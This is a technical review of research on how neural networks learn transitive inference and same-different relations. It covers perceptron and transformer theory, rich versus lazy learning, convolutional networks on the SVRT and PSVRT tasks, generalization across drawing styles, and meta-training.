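The strategies may also compete during learning. Russin and colleagues cite a 2006 experiment in which people took midazolam, a drug that temporarily impairs explicit memory, before learning an order. They later did better on untrained pairs, although each group had only 11 people. Similarly, switching off a transformer's premise-reading heads while it reasoned through a fixed list improved its later memory for untrained pairs. But in other training settings, reasoning did not consistently weaken what the networks stored, so this evidence is tentative.

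### Written reasoning on long and branching orders

Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) found in *Boule or Baguette?* that written reasoning does not always help most on long chains, although it should if working through premises step by step works for any order. They built a set of more than 23 million statements in propositional logic, each with a proof that it is true or false. They trained language models only on statements with shorter proofs, either to answer directly or to write the proof first, and tested them on statements with longer proofs.

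Writing proofs usually helped on sets with a wide variety of statements but hurt on narrow sets, including one whose proofs were very long. On that set, direct answers from a model with 7 billion parameters were up to 50 percentage points more accurate than answers reached through proofs. In many of its failures, the proof-writing model never finished the proof.

To study this in a simpler setting, Tong and colleagues arranged symbols in B separate branches of D symbols each. A network received two symbols and had to output whether the first led to the second. Training used pairs up to a certain distance apart, and testing used pairs further apart. One network answered immediately, while another listed the whole branch containing the second symbol before answering. The table shows how each network's limits changed with its width H, the number of hidden units.

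| Measure | Direct answer | Written list |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on longer distances as branches are added | Falls roughly as 1/B² | Does not fall |
| Longest branches it can learn | Proportional to H | Proportional to √H |
| Largest number of branches it can learn | Proportional to H² | Proportional to H² |

More branches harm the direct network because the "no" examples pair each symbol with symbols from all the other branches, so training pushes the output further towards "no" as branches are added. The training data contains no distant pairs from the same branch to counteract this, so the network wrongly rejects them. If the average output falls in proportion to the number of branches, B, while its spread stays the same, a standard inequality limits the share of correct "yes" answers to roughly 1/B².

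The written list removes the difference between near and distant pairs. This network has no information about position, and its input always contains the first symbol plus every symbol in the second symbol's branch. A distant pair therefore produces the same collection of symbols as a close pair from training, so a network that has learned the close pairs perfectly will also get the distant ones right.

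Long branches are a problem for the written list because the network averages all the symbols it has read. If the answer is yes, the first symbol appears twice, which increases the variance of the average by a factor of 1 + 2/L for a sequence of L symbols. With 30 symbols, the increase is only 7%. According to this analysis, if branches double in length, a network that writes the list has to be four times as wide, while a direct network only has to be twice as wide.

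This experiment does not test the direction of an order, because the wrong pairs always came from different branches. The network only had to detect whether two symbols shared a branch. The direct network gives both symbols about equal weight, so it would probably also accept a reversed pair. The results are therefore about grouping more than transitive inference. They do fit Russin and colleagues' finding that variety favours reasoning from the context, and they also show that long reasoning has a drawback.

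The logic models also learned from fixed, correct proofs. Many current reasoning models instead develop their own reasoning through reinforcement learning, and these experiments do not show whether those models would have the same difficulty.

### Does comparing ranks count as inference?

*Transitive inference in non-humans?* (Phillips, 2022) argues that success on the usual animal task need not show transitive inference. One reason is that transitivity is not among the premises. Someone can prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C. An animal that chooses B over D has extended the trained relation to a new pair.

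Phillips calls this transitive closure, which means adding just enough pairs to make a relation transitive. For example, "is a parent of" is not transitive, and its closure is "is an ancestor of". A simple operation, similar to multiplying a matrix by itself, can compute the closure by combining pairs such as BC and CD into BD. Even a very simple nervous system might be able to do this, which could explain why so many species pass transitive inference tests.

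The other reason is that animals learn one set of premises over many rewarded trials, while human adults can take in new premises at a glance and immediately draw a conclusion. Phillips proposes testing animals in the same way. A screen would show the premise pairs of a five-item series, with a red dot marking the higher item in each pair, alongside the unmarked pair B and D. An animal that had mastered one series should then choose correctly the first time it saw a series of new items.

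Russin and colleagues' account addresses the point about speed fairly well. In their study, the transformers, the human participants and many of the language models could order new items from premises they had just received. The copying network that Geerts and colleagues trained on neighbouring pairs would fail such a test, but their network trained on linear rules would pass it, apparently by fitting ranks to the premises. Success with new items therefore shows fast learning, but not necessarily step-by-step reasoning.

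The objection about transitivity is harder to answer. An additive network cannot represent a cycle, so it would choose B over D even if the relation were not transitive. Step-by-step inference from the premises does not solve this, since the same steps applied to "is a parent of" would lead to the false conclusion that people are parents of their grandchildren.

None of these experiments tested whether a learner withholds the conclusion when it does not follow. The human experiment with new images used preference among aliens, which is similar to Phillips's example of a relation that need not be transitive. But the instructions included a worked example of combining clues, so participants had learned to treat the relation as transitive.

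Comparing ranks is inference in the limited sense that it produces new, correct conclusions from learned premises. Calling it logical reasoning would require evidence that the learner treats transitive and non-transitive relations differently. Researchers could test a language model for this using premises about ancestors (transitive) and parents (non-transitive).

Russin and colleagues know of no nonhuman animal that has shown a reversed distance effect. Researchers could use Phillips's procedure to look for this effect in animals, but they would need lists longer than five items to compare distances without end items.

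## How a simple network learns sameness

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that ordinary neural networks cannot learn sameness in a form that extends to new symbols.

### Marcus's argument

Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, restate the argument as a point about how training works. It can be set out in steps:

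1. Each symbol has its own input unit, which is 1 when the symbol is present and 0 otherwise (a one-hot code).
2. Training changes the weights from an input unit in proportion to that unit's activity, so a unit at 0 leaves its weights unchanged.
3. If a symbol never appears in training, its unit stays at 0 throughout.
4. At the test, the weights from that unit therefore still have their random starting values.
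5. The network's answer on a pair of new symbols depends on those random values and not on anything it learned about sameness.

The earlier example used a star, a cross and a triangle in training and a moon and a key at the test. Each position therefore needs five input units, and a pair needs ten. The moon has one unit in the first position and a different unit in the second, and nothing in the input links the two. Both "moon, moon" and "moon, key" activate two units that were not active in training.

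Marcus concluded that networks need built-in symbolic operations to reason about sameness. Geiger and colleagues agree that the conclusion about new symbols follows for one-hot inputs, but point out that modern networks rarely use them.

Describing items by their properties does not always avoid the problem. If one input unit stands for "circle" and no circle appears in training, the weights from that unit never change. A network trained on red squares and blue circles could still handle a blue square, because both properties appeared in training. A graded property such as height causes less trouble, since its unit is active for every item.

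### Random vectors and new vocabularies

Geiger and colleagues replaced the one-hot code with random vectors. Every number in such a vector is almost certainly nonzero, so training changes every input weight, and the same weights later process the new symbols.

A perceptron can represent sameness exactly with this code. For each position in the two vectors a and b, one hidden unit computes the positive part of aᵢ − bᵢ and another computes the positive part of bᵢ − aᵢ. The sum over all hidden units is the total absolute difference, which is zero only if the vectors are identical. This doesn't show whether training finds a solution that works for new vectors.

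To find out, they trained a network with one hidden layer on pairs of random vectors, with identical vectors in half the pairs, and tested it on vectors not used in training. With vectors of ten numbers and 100 hidden units, its accuracy rose above chance almost immediately, but it needed more than 1,000 examples to become nearly perfect. The network learned faster if the vectors had first been adjusted to encode yes-or-no properties, even though those properties were unrelated to sameness. These results come from the best of many training settings, so they show that such a network can learn the relation but don't show that it would with every setting.

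The researchers also tested networks on the relation between relations, which Premack thought might require language. The network received two pairs and had to answer yes if both were "same" or both were "different". A network with two hidden layers needed more than 20,000 examples. The researchers then took a network already trained on simple sameness and applied it three times, once to each pair and once to the two results. It performed above chance with no further training and was nearly perfect within 2,000 examples. The researchers had arranged the three steps by hand, so the network did not have to learn that the task could be split this way.

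A third task was closer to the original infant experiments. A recurrent network was trained on sequences of the form ABA, with no counterexamples, and had to continue the pattern with new items. It succeeded, but only after tens of thousands of training examples, whereas infants in these experiments hear dozens or hundreds. The reply to Marcus is therefore convincing about what networks can learn, but these networks are poor models of how quickly people learn it.

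### What training can and cannot find

*When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2023) proves a version of Marcus's objection for perceptrons with one-hot inputs. If C and D never appear in training, swapping the connections from the C and D units in the second position has no effect on training, because both units are always at 0. The swap also doesn't change the distribution of starting weights, because all the weights are drawn at random from the same distribution. But it makes the network respond to CC as it would have responded to CD. The network's output, averaged over random starting weights, must therefore be the same for CC and CD.

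If the correct outputs are +1 for "same" and −1 for "different", the expected squared error on at least one of these two pairs is 1 or more. A network that always answered 0 would have an error of exactly 1 on each pair. Some weights solve the task, but training does not find them, even with more data or rich learning. The proof covers rich learning because it allows the hidden weights to change freely.

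Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer can label new symbols correctly even if training changes only its last layer. Each symbol has its own random vector, which is the same in every position, and attention compares positions by taking dot products between their vectors. This lets the network distinguish a matching pair such as AA from a non-matching pair such as AB, whichever symbols they contain. A new pair CC is therefore about as similar to the training examples as AA is, and the network gives it roughly the average label of the "same" pairs.

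The guarantee requires plenty of varied data. With high probability, the error on a new pair is at most

C√(log(1/δ)/n) + C√(1/ρ)

where C is a constant, n is the number of training examples, δ controls the probability that the bound fails, and ρ measures the diversity of the symbols. If 100 symbols are equally common, ρ is 50, because each symbol appears in 2% of the "different" pairs. Halving the second term takes four times as many symbols. In experiments, transformers needed a surprisingly large number of examples for such simple tasks. Adding one trainable number to each attention head, which makes it easier to compare symbols directly, reduced the amount by about a factor of ten on several tasks.

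Transformers also struggle when the answer is a new symbol. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that, in a task that only requires repeating the input, a transformer with very large embeddings makes no progress on unseen symbols early in training. A different extra number in each head removes this obstacle.

The two main theorems do not compare the architectures on equal terms. The transformer uses the same vector for a symbol in both positions, while the perceptron has separate, unrelated weights for each position. A perceptron that receives random vectors can also use the fact that identical symbols have identical vectors, so the theorem does not contradict the results of Geiger and colleagues.

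Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, disputed the broader conclusion that perceptrons cannot reason about relations. In one of their tasks, a network was given five points on a circle and had to pick the one closest to a sixth. The perceptron made fewer errors than a transformer using the same amount of computation, and it continued to work when the circle changed size. But after training on points listed in clockwise order, none of the networks could handle a scrambled list. The inputs were points in a plane, so the test never activated an input unit that had been unused in training. The results therefore limit the theorem's scope but do not refute it.

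### Four hidden units that detect sameness

In their later work on learning richness, Tong and Pehlevan ask what a perceptron learns when it succeeds, and how many symbols it needs. They start with a solution built by hand from four hidden units. If s is the sum of the numbers in z, and s′ is the sum of the numbers in z′, the output is

f(z, z′) = |s + s′| − ρ|s − s′|

Here ρ is the size of the negative readout weights relative to the positive ones (not the diversity measure above). A positive output means "same". Each absolute value takes two hidden units, because a ReLU unit responds to only one sign.

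Take z = (0.3, −0.1) and z′ = (−0.2, 0.5), so that s = 0.2 and s′ = 0.3. The table shows the activity of each hidden unit.

| Weights for the two items | Readout weight | Same pair (z, z) | Different pair (z, z′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (1, 1) | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| (−1, −1) and (−1, −1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | −ρ | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) and (1, 1) | −ρ | 0 | 0.1 |

The output for the same pair is 0.4 for any ρ, because the two items cancel exactly in the last two units. The output for the different pair is 0.5 − 0.1ρ, which is wrong at ρ = 1 (0.4) and right at ρ = 10 (−0.5).

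This network never makes a mistake on a same pair. On different pairs of random symbols, it is correct with probability (2/π) arctan ρ, which is 50% for ρ = 1, 94% for ρ = 10 and over 99% for ρ = 100. It errs when two different vectors have nearly the same sum.

The weights for the two items point in the same direction in the first two units (parallel weights) and in opposite directions in the last two (antiparallel weights). More generally, a unit with weights v for both items responds to v · (z + z′), and a unit with weights v and −v responds to v · (z − z′). The direction v need not be (1, 1), so a larger network can compare the items along many directions at once.

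If z and z′ are unrelated, z + z′ and z − z′ have roughly the same length, so the parallel and antiparallel units respond about equally when averaged over many directions. Negative readouts only moderately larger than the positive ones are then enough to produce the answer "different", so ρ does not have to be very large.

### Why rich training finds parallel and antiparallel weights

Earlier theory suggests that rich networks trained to classify tend towards a maximum-margin solution, which separates the classes as widely as possible for weights of a given size. Tong and Pehlevan prove that this solution consists of parallel and antiparallel weights in a simplified version of their network.

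The reason is visible in a single hidden unit that squares its input. Let its weights be v₁ for the first item and v₂ for the second. Its average response is ‖v₁ + v₂‖²/d to same pairs and (‖v₁‖² + ‖v₂‖²)/d to different pairs, where d is the length of each item vector. The difference is

2(v₁ · v₂)/d

A unit with a positive readout should make this difference as large as possible, which for a fixed total weight size means v₁ = v₂. A unit with a negative readout should make it as negative as possible, which means v₁ = −v₂.

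The theorem assumes squaring units instead of ReLUs, readout weights fixed at +1 or −1, and an unlimited number of symbols and examples. It also concerns the solution that maximizes the average margin, whereas the usual maximum-margin solution maximizes the smallest margin. It therefore does not establish what happens in an ordinary network trained on five symbols.

For that case, Tong and Pehlevan use an approximation in which each training pair either adds its two symbols to a hidden unit's weights or subtracts them. When a different pair such as AB activates a unit with a negative readout, training adds A to the unit's weights for the first item and B to its weights for the second. When AA activates the unit, training subtracts A from both. This subtraction stops once the two contributions of A cancel, so A tends to end up positive in one position and negative in the other. In units with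 positive readouts, the updates have the opposite signs and make the two contributions agree.

Simulations of full networks produced the predicted weights. They also produced larger negative readouts, with an average ratio of about 1.56 in networks trained on 32 symbols. With a ratio of 1.5, the approximation gives the accuracy on new symbols as

accuracy ≈ ½ + ½Φ(√(2(L² − L) / (13(π − 2))))

where L is the number of training symbols and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The leading ½ represents same pairs, which the network always gets right.

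| Training symbols | Predicted accuracy on new symbols |
|---|---|
| 2 | 75% |
| 3 | 91% |
| 4 | 95% |
| 5 | 97% |
| 10 | over 99.9% |

The formula does not apply when there are only two symbols. The positive and negative readouts are then about equal in size, so the network performs at chance on pairs of different items. With more symbols, the hidden units have more directions in which to compare the items. The length of the item vectors, d, does not appear in the formula, and in simulations the rich network's accuracy did not depend on it.

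The formula agrees closely with the simulations, but it is not derived entirely from theory. The ratio of 1.5 comes from trained networks. A rough theoretical estimate was 2, which would raise the prediction for three symbols from 91% to 96%. Tong and Pehlevan also had to guess how many of the hidden units' responses are effectively independent. The measured accuracies are somewhat favourable too, because they use each network's best test score from any point in training.

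### Why lazy networks need more symbols

A lazy network's weights hardly move from their random starting values, so they cannot become parallel or antiparallel. The network can only compare a new pair with its training pairs. This still helps, because a new same pair (z, z) overlaps more strongly with same pairs than with different ones. Its dot product with a same training pair (a, a) is 2(z · a), which has an average square of about 4/d, while its dot product with a different pair (a, b) has an average square of only 2/d.

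The clue from each training pair thus shrinks as the vectors get longer. Over P independent training pairs, the total evidence grows in proportion to P/d, while the random fluctuations grow in proportion to √P. The evidence dominates once P is much larger than d². Tong and Pehlevan prove that the error of a very wide lazy network is at most of order

exp(−L/d²)

If the vector length d doubles, four times as many training symbols are enough to keep this bound the same. The bound gives a number of symbols that suffices in the worst case, so a lazy network might need fewer. In simulations, however, the number needed grew roughly with d² and often reached hundreds or thousands.

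This result also connects the lazy network to Boix-Adserà and colleagues' theorem. As random vectors get longer, they become closer to orthogonal, like one-hot codes, and the overlaps that the lazy network relies on shrink toward zero. The overlaps also shrink in a rich network, but the responses of its parallel and antiparallel units shrink together, so the sign of the output can stay the same. With one-hot codes, the overlap between a new symbol and every training symbol is exactly zero, so rich learning can't generalize to the new symbol either.

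### Noise and drawn shapes

Exact identity is an unusually strict definition of sameness, so Tong and Pehlevan also added random noise to each item. They compared their networks with two ideal observers. One assumes that every item is a noisy copy of a training symbol, and the other allows for any symbol. With enough training symbols, rich networks became as accurate as the observer that allows for any symbol. Lazier networks usually levelled off at a lower accuracy, though when noise was high they still did better than the observer limited to the training symbols.

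The better observer's rule shows why parallel and antiparallel weights remain useful. If the noise has variance σ² compared with the symbols, the observer should answer "same" when

‖z + z′‖² − ((2 + σ²)/σ²) · ‖z − z′‖²

exceeds a threshold. Like the hand-built network, this rule compares a sum with a difference and gives the difference more weight. With σ² = 1, the difference counts three times as much. As the noise disappears, the weight on the difference grows without limit, just as the four-unit network becomes perfect only for very large ρ.

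Tong and Pehlevan then gave the same kind of perceptron whole images, with the pixels joined into one vector. In PSVRT, an image contains two blocks of random pixels, and the network must say whether the blocks match. Richer networks needed fewer training patterns to handle new ones. The richest also stayed perfectly accurate as the images became larger, while lazier networks got worse.

The Pentomino task uses shapes made of five joined squares. Two shapes count as the same if one is a rotation of the other, but not if it is a mirror image. This definition gives 18 shapes, some of which appeared only in the test. Rich networks again generalized from fewer shapes, although their accuracy fell somewhat in larger images. In 2016, Gülçehre and Bengio found that a perceptron did no better than chance on this task and used the result to argue for teaching networks in stages. Tong and Pehlevan's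 rich networks succeeded without staged teaching.

The learned weights resembled those in the simpler task. Displayed as images, the weights of units with strong positive readouts had the same pattern in every part of the picture, while those of units with strong negative readouts had opposite patterns in some neighbouring parts. In both tasks the shapes always occupied cells of a fixed grid, which probably helped, because a perceptron has no built-in way to recognize a pattern that has moved by a few pixels. The richest network did worst on photographs.

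### Why rich learning helps here and hurt transitive inference

Rich learning reduced the number of symbols needed for same-different judgement, but Lippl and colleagues found that it damaged transitive inference. Tong and Pehlevan do not discuss transitive inference, so any explanation of the contrast must be inferred from separate experiments.

One possible explanation is that only the same-different test has new items. In transitive inference, a network can use stored ranks to judge new pairs of familiar items, but with new symbols it helps if training can turn the hidden units into general detectors of sameness.

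Lippl and Stachenfeld's results count against this explanation. Rich learning helps in their task of matching items by group, even though the test also uses new pairings of familiar items, so new pairings alone do not make rich learning harmful.

| Task | What is new at test | Can one score per item and position solve it? | Effect of rich learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitive inference | Pairings | Yes | Harmful in Lippl and colleagues' networks |
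| Matching groups | Pairings | No | Helpful |
| Same-different | Items | No | Helpful |

The table suggests that the form of the relation matters more. A sum of two scores can represent a ranking but not sameness, because its outputs on AA and BB would add up to the same total as its outputs on AB and BA. It cannot represent matching groups for the same reason.

This would be a problem even with familiar symbols. Suppose A and B appear in training, but never with themselves or each other. If the item vectors are orthogonal, a network with a fixed hidden layer scores each of the four untrained pairs (AA, AB, BA and BB) by adding one score for each item, so it must get at least one pair wrong. Testing whether a rich network gets all four right would help separate the two explanations.

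The relation's form explains why rich learning is useful for sameness, but not why it should harm transitive inference. A rich network can learn a ranking, and Kay and colleagues' recurrent networks did so even though their internal weights changed in training. Training coverage may also matter. Same-different training can include every combination of the training symbols, whereas training on a seven-item transitive inference task includes only 12 of the 42 ordered pairs, which leaves more room for a solution that fits the training pairs and fails elsewhere.

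Rich learning is not always necessary for learning sameness, either. The transformer in Boix-Adserà and colleagues' proof has fixed internal weights and still generalizes, because its attention compares the two symbols from the start. The benefit of rich learning that Tong and Pehlevan found may be specific to networks that must learn to make this comparison.

Tong and Pehlevan speculate that differences in learning richness could explain why people learn sameness quickly while pigeons need long training, though it is not clear how to measure richness in a living brain. If each species had one fixed level of richness, and if rich learning harmed transitive inference in brains as it did in Lippl and colleagues' networks, people should be good at sameness and poor at transitive inference. People are good at both, so either richness varies between tasks or brain regions, or the result does not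 apply to people.

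## Convolutional networks on drawn shapes

Most of the networks discussed so far received two items as separate vectors, each in a fixed part of the input. In a picture, the two shapes can be anywhere, so a network has to find both, separate what each one looks like from where it is, and compare them.

A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in an image, so two identical shapes produce the same pattern of responses in two places. That is enough to recognize a single shape wherever it appears. To compare two shapes, a later layer must relate the responses in one place to those in the other, and adding up features over the whole image does not do this. For example, a total of four corners and two curves could come from two identical shapes with two corners and one curve each, or from one shape with four corners and another with two curves.

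### The Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test

*Comparing machines and humans on a visual categorization test* (Fleuret, Li and colleagues, 2011) introduced the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test (SVRT), a set of 23 problems. Each image is a black-and-white square, 128 pixels wide, containing randomly generated closed outlines. A rule divides the images of each problem into two categories. In problem 1, for example, the two shapes in an image are identical apart from their position in one category and different in the other. Other problems concern spatial relations, such as whether a small shape lies inside a large one.

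Twenty people sorted the images one at a time, with feedback, until they got seven right in a row or had seen 35. Nineteen of them succeeded on problem 1, after about three images on average.

The researchers compared these people with standard learning algorithms of the time. The better one, boosting, combines many simple tests on measurements of the image. After 10,000 training examples of problem 1, boosting had an error rate of 42.7% when its only measurements were counts of black pixels in rectangles. Edge measurements reduced the error to 12.6%, and frequency measurements reduced it to 1.6%.

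Fleuret and colleagues attribute such improvements to symmetries that the frequency measurements expose. A short calculation shows how this could work for problem 1. If an image contains two copies of a shape separated by a displacement d, its power at frequency f is

|S(f)|² · (2 + 2 cos(2πf · d))

where S is the frequency spectrum of one copy. The second factor drops to zero at regular intervals, which leaves stripes in the spectrum. Two different shapes generally leave no such stripes. An algorithm could therefore score well on problem 1 without locating either shape.

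Some problems also contained accidental clues. In problem 8, a simple measure of the black pixels' spread separated the categories with an error of only 9%.

### Small networks and larger images

In *Not-So-CLEVR*, Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018) trained nine small convolutional networks, with two, four or six convolutional layers, on a million images of each SVRT problem. The networks learned many of the spatial problems well but did worse on the same-different problems. In problem 20, the task is to tell whether one shape is the mirror image of the other. People had needed about six images to learn this, but even the best network was not clearly above chance.

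Depth also mattered more on the same-different problems, where the deeper networks did significantly better than the shallower ones. On the spatial problems, the best and worst networks differed by less than 10%.

SVRT problems differ in the number and arrangement of their shapes, which could have made some problems harder than others. To remove this confound, Kim and colleagues built a parametric version, PSVRT, in which every image can be used for two tasks. Each item is a square of random black and white pixels on a blank background. In the same-different task, the network classifies images by whether at least two items are identical. In the spatial task, it classifies them by whether the items are arranged more horizontally or more vertically.

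The researchers began with a network that learned both tasks on images 60 pixels wide, each containing two items 4 pixels wide. They changed one setting at a time and retrained the network from scratch, ten times per setting, on 20 million images.

| Setting | Range | Spatial task | Same-different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of each item | 3 to 7 pixels | No effect | No clear effect |
| Width of the image | 30 to 180 pixels | No effect | Lower accuracy; above 60 pixels, more than half the runs never left chance |
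| Number of items | 2 to 6 | No effect | Lower accuracy |

Among the runs that learned sameness, accuracy averaged over training fell from about 95% to 80% as image size or the number of items increased. A wider network and a deeper one reached higher accuracy when they learned, but more often failed to learn.

Kim and colleagues concluded that the networks were memorizing arrangements of items rather than learning the rule, because image size should not affect a network that has learned the rule. They hypothesize that the networks learn "subtraction templates", filters with one positive and one negative region. If both regions contain the same pattern, their contributions cancel. The antiparallel weights in the perceptron work on the same principle, but each template works for only one displacement between the items.

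This explanation fits the results. Two items 4 pixels wide have about 1,400 possible displacements in an image 30 pixels wide, 6,300 at 60 pixels and 62,000 at 180 pixels. If a network needs a template for each displacement, the task should be much harder in larger images. Widening the items from 3 to 7 pixels increases the number of possible patterns from 512 to about 560 trillion but hardly changes the number of displacements, and it did not make the task harder.

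"Memorization" therefore has an unusual meaning here, because the networks kept receiving newly generated images, so they were not recalling old ones, and they handled an enormous variety of items. The hypothesis also doesn't explain why accuracy fell when images had more items, since the same templates should still work, as Kim and colleagues point out. Tong and Pehlevan's rich perceptrons stayed accurate on larger PSVRT images, but the items in those images occupied cells of a fixed grid, which allows far fewer displacements.

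### One object per channel

In another experiment, Kim and colleagues split each PSVRT image by hand into separate images, each with one item in its original position. Two copies of the same convolutional network processed these images, and a classifier compared their outputs. This design, called a Siamese network, learned the same-different task within 5 million examples at every image size, and larger images were almost no harder.

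The network no longer had to work out which features belonged to which object, so it could discard each object's position without mixing up the two. Kim and colleagues took this as evidence that visual reasoning needs some way of isolating objects, which in the brain probably involves attention, working memory and other feedback processes. They did not present the network as a solution, because they had separated the objects for it.

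They also tested a relation network, which applies one small network to every pair of locations in an image and adds up the results. The items came in two shapes and six colours, and training left out one of the twelve combinations, such as a cyan square. Training accuracy rose to about 90%, but accuracy on pairs containing the missing combination stayed at chance. Both the colour and the shape had appeared in training, so the failure was not due to untrained input units, which were the cause in Marcus's argument.

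### Deeper networks learn the original test

Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, showed that a larger convolutional network could learn all 23 SVRT problems. They used ResNet-50, a 50-layer network already trained to classify photographs from a large collection called ImageNet. It scored above 90% on every problem with 28,000 training images for each, whereas Kim and colleagues had used a million.

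ResNet-50 solves these problems without feedback connections, so feedback is not necessary for them. Funke and colleagues also objected to the comparison with people, who come to the experiment with a lifetime of visual experience. A network that takes longer than people to learn a task may still solve it in a similar way.

Same-different problems were still harder to learn. With only 1,000 training images, ResNet-50 did worse on them than on the spatial problems. Starting from random weights also reduced accuracy more on the same-different problems, so training on photographs had contributed to the network's success.

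Depth alone does not explain which networks learn same-different tasks. In *Solving the Same-Different Task with Convolutional Neural Networks*, Messina, Amato and colleagues (2021) tested several architectures on four SVRT problems. Newer networks learned them, but VGG-19, an older 19-layer design, stayed at chance despite being much deeper than the networks of Kim and colleagues.

These successes may also be due more to SVRT than to the networks. In *Arguments for the Unsuitability of Convolutional Neural Networks for Non-Local Tasks* (2021), Stabinger, Peer and Rodríguez-Sánchez point out that different SVRT shapes rarely look even roughly alike, so an approximate comparison is enough to tell them apart. A ResNet did poorly on a more tightly controlled same-different task, described in *Evaluating the Progress of Deep Learning for Visual Relational Concepts* (2020).

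### The same relation in other styles

Funke and colleagues tested each network on new shapes drawn in the same way as the training shapes. Guillermo Puebla and Jeffrey Bowers asked whether the relation would carry over to shapes drawn differently. In *The role of object-centric representations, guided attention, and external memory*, Puebla and Bowers (2023) write that the convolutional networks in their first study mostly succeeded on images that looked like the training images. According to Nautilus' *Same or Different?*, changing the outline from one pixel thick to two often reduced accuracy from near perfect to barely above chance.

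Puebla and Bowers (2024) ran a later and larger test in *Visual Reasoning in Object-Centric Deep Neural Networks*. They trained ResNet-50, again pretrained on ImageNet, on 28,000 images of SVRT outlines and tested it on 13 other styles, including polygons, filled shapes, arrows, rectangles and pairs of connected circles. They repeated the experiment with three related tasks. Two of these tasks require comparing relations between pairs of shapes, and they had larger training sets. The table gives averages over ten runs.

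| Task | Training style | Average of 13 other styles | Styles above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are two shapes the same? | 99.0% | 68.9% | Irregular, Open |
| Which of two shapes matches a third? | 99.2% | 65.1% | Irregular, Open |
| Do two pairs show the same relation? | 99.0% | 66.3% | Irregular, Open |
| Which of two pairs shows the same relation as a third pair? | 93.3% | 62.6% | Irregular |

"Irregular" shapes are polygons with uneven sides, and "Open" shapes are similar but have a gap in the outline. Both look much like the training shapes. Judging from the figures, average accuracy on the other eleven styles in the basic same-different task was only 63% to 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

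Training on more styles did not solve the problem. Puebla and Bowers trained ResNet-50 on a mixture that included polygons, filled shapes, coloured outlines and arrows, but it still did not generalize well to rectangles, straight lines, connected squares and connected circles. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) reports that smaller convolutional networks trained in the ordinary way on ten styles also remained mostly at chance.

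In their first study, Puebla and Bowers gave each object its own channel by using a Siamese network. This only partly improved accuracy on unfamiliar styles, and it helped less than separate channels had on PSVRT. Separating the objects makes the comparison easier to learn, but the network still has to represent each object in a way that works in the new style.

### What a high score leaves open

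A network could score almost perfectly on new shapes without a general ability to judge sameness. Suppose it describes every shape by ten yes-or-no features, such as whether the shape is taller than it is wide, and answers "same" when all ten match. If two unrelated outlines have a 50% chance of matching on each feature, independently of the other features, they match on all ten about once in 1,000 pairs. Identical outlines always match, so with equal numbers of same and different pairs, the network is right 99.95% of the time.

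Now suppose the shapes are connected circles, which differ only in whether the small circle is above or below the large one. If none of the ten features encodes this difference, the network answers "same" every time and scores 50%.

This network compares shapes and applies one rule to all of them, but its descriptions of the shapes are too coarse. A low score in a new style therefore does not prove that a network lacks the relation. The styles in Puebla and Bowers's test differ both in appearance and in how easy it is to tell two shapes apart. In the straight-line style, for instance, the two lines in an image have the same tilt and can differ only in length.

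Some of their comparisons avoid this problem. The researchers generated the "Wider" shapes exactly like the irregular polygons, but with lines two pixels thick, and made the "Filled" shapes by filling such polygons with black. ResNet-50 scored above 90% on the irregular polygons but not on either variant, although the shapes in the "different" pairs differed just as much. These results are stronger evidence that ResNet-50's comparison depended on how the shapes were drawn.

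A poor decision threshold could still lower the scores. If thicker lines raise the network's output on every image, the network may classify too many pairs as "same" even though same pairs still get higher outputs than different pairs. In a separate experiment on whether an outline was closed or open, Funke and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the best threshold for each new style before measuring accuracy. ResNet-50 scored 99.95% on the training style, but even with this adjustment it was almost at chance for some changes in line width and colour. People scored 88% on the original images, which they saw for a tenth of a second, and 91% when the lines were white instead of black.

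The same experiment showed how hard it is to guess which cues a task contains. A network limited to patches of 33 by 33 pixels could tell whether an outline was closed almost 90% of the time, apparently by detecting the loose end of a short line. The task had seemed to require following the outline all the way round.

Even perfect accuracy across styles can be misleading. Puebla and Bowers tested ESBN, a network that receives each object as a separate image. ESBN learned the task quickly and scored perfectly on every other style when each object was centred in its image, but it could not learn the task when the objects were in random positions. With centred objects, it was checking whether the two images matched pixel for pixel, and reversing a single pixel changed its answer from "same" to "different". The Siamese network of Kim and colleagues could not have relied on this method, because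 its items kept their random positions.

### Controls for a convincing test

These experiments suggest several controls for testing whether a network has learned sameness from images:

- Test the network on several styles that were not in its training set, and report each one separately. *MindSet* (2024) provides a public dataset with ten types of shape for this purpose.
- Change one visual property at a time, such as line thickness, so that a drop in accuracy has a clear cause.
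- Include different pairs that differ only in a small detail, and check that people can see the difference.
- Place the objects at random, and include displacements between them that did not occur in training.
- Use the same images for a second task, as in PSVRT, to check whether the difficulty comes from the relation or from the images.
- Choose the best decision threshold for each style, using images kept separate from the final test, and report accuracy with and without this adjustment.
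- Run simple methods on the same images, such as pixel counts, frequency measurements and networks that see only small patches. If one of them succeeds, a high score is weak evidence of comparing objects.
- Train the network several times, both from random weights and from pretrained ones, and report how many runs fail to learn.

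## Training methods and architectures designed for comparison

Convolutional networks can judge sameness almost perfectly in the style of drawing they trained on and still fail in another. Some researchers have tried to fix this by changing how the networks train, and others by building the comparison of items into the architecture.

### Meta-training an ordinary network

In *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, Max Gupta and colleagues used the same small convolutional networks as Kim and colleagues. The images came in ten styles, including SVRT outlines, irregular polygons and arrows. They trained the networks with MAML, a form of meta-training that looks for starting weights from which a network can adapt quickly. These networks adapt by ordinary gradient descent, unlike the meta-trained networks that learn a new order through plastic weights.

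Training consists of short episodes, each in a single style. An episode has a support set of 4, 6, 8 or 10 labelled images and a query set of three more. It involves two loops:

- In the inner loop, a copy of the network starts from the shared weights θ and takes a gradient step on the support set. Its new weights are φ = θ − α∇L_support(θ), where L is the error and α = 0.01.
- In the outer loop, the copy labels the query images, and training adjusts θ to reduce the copy's error, L_query(φ).

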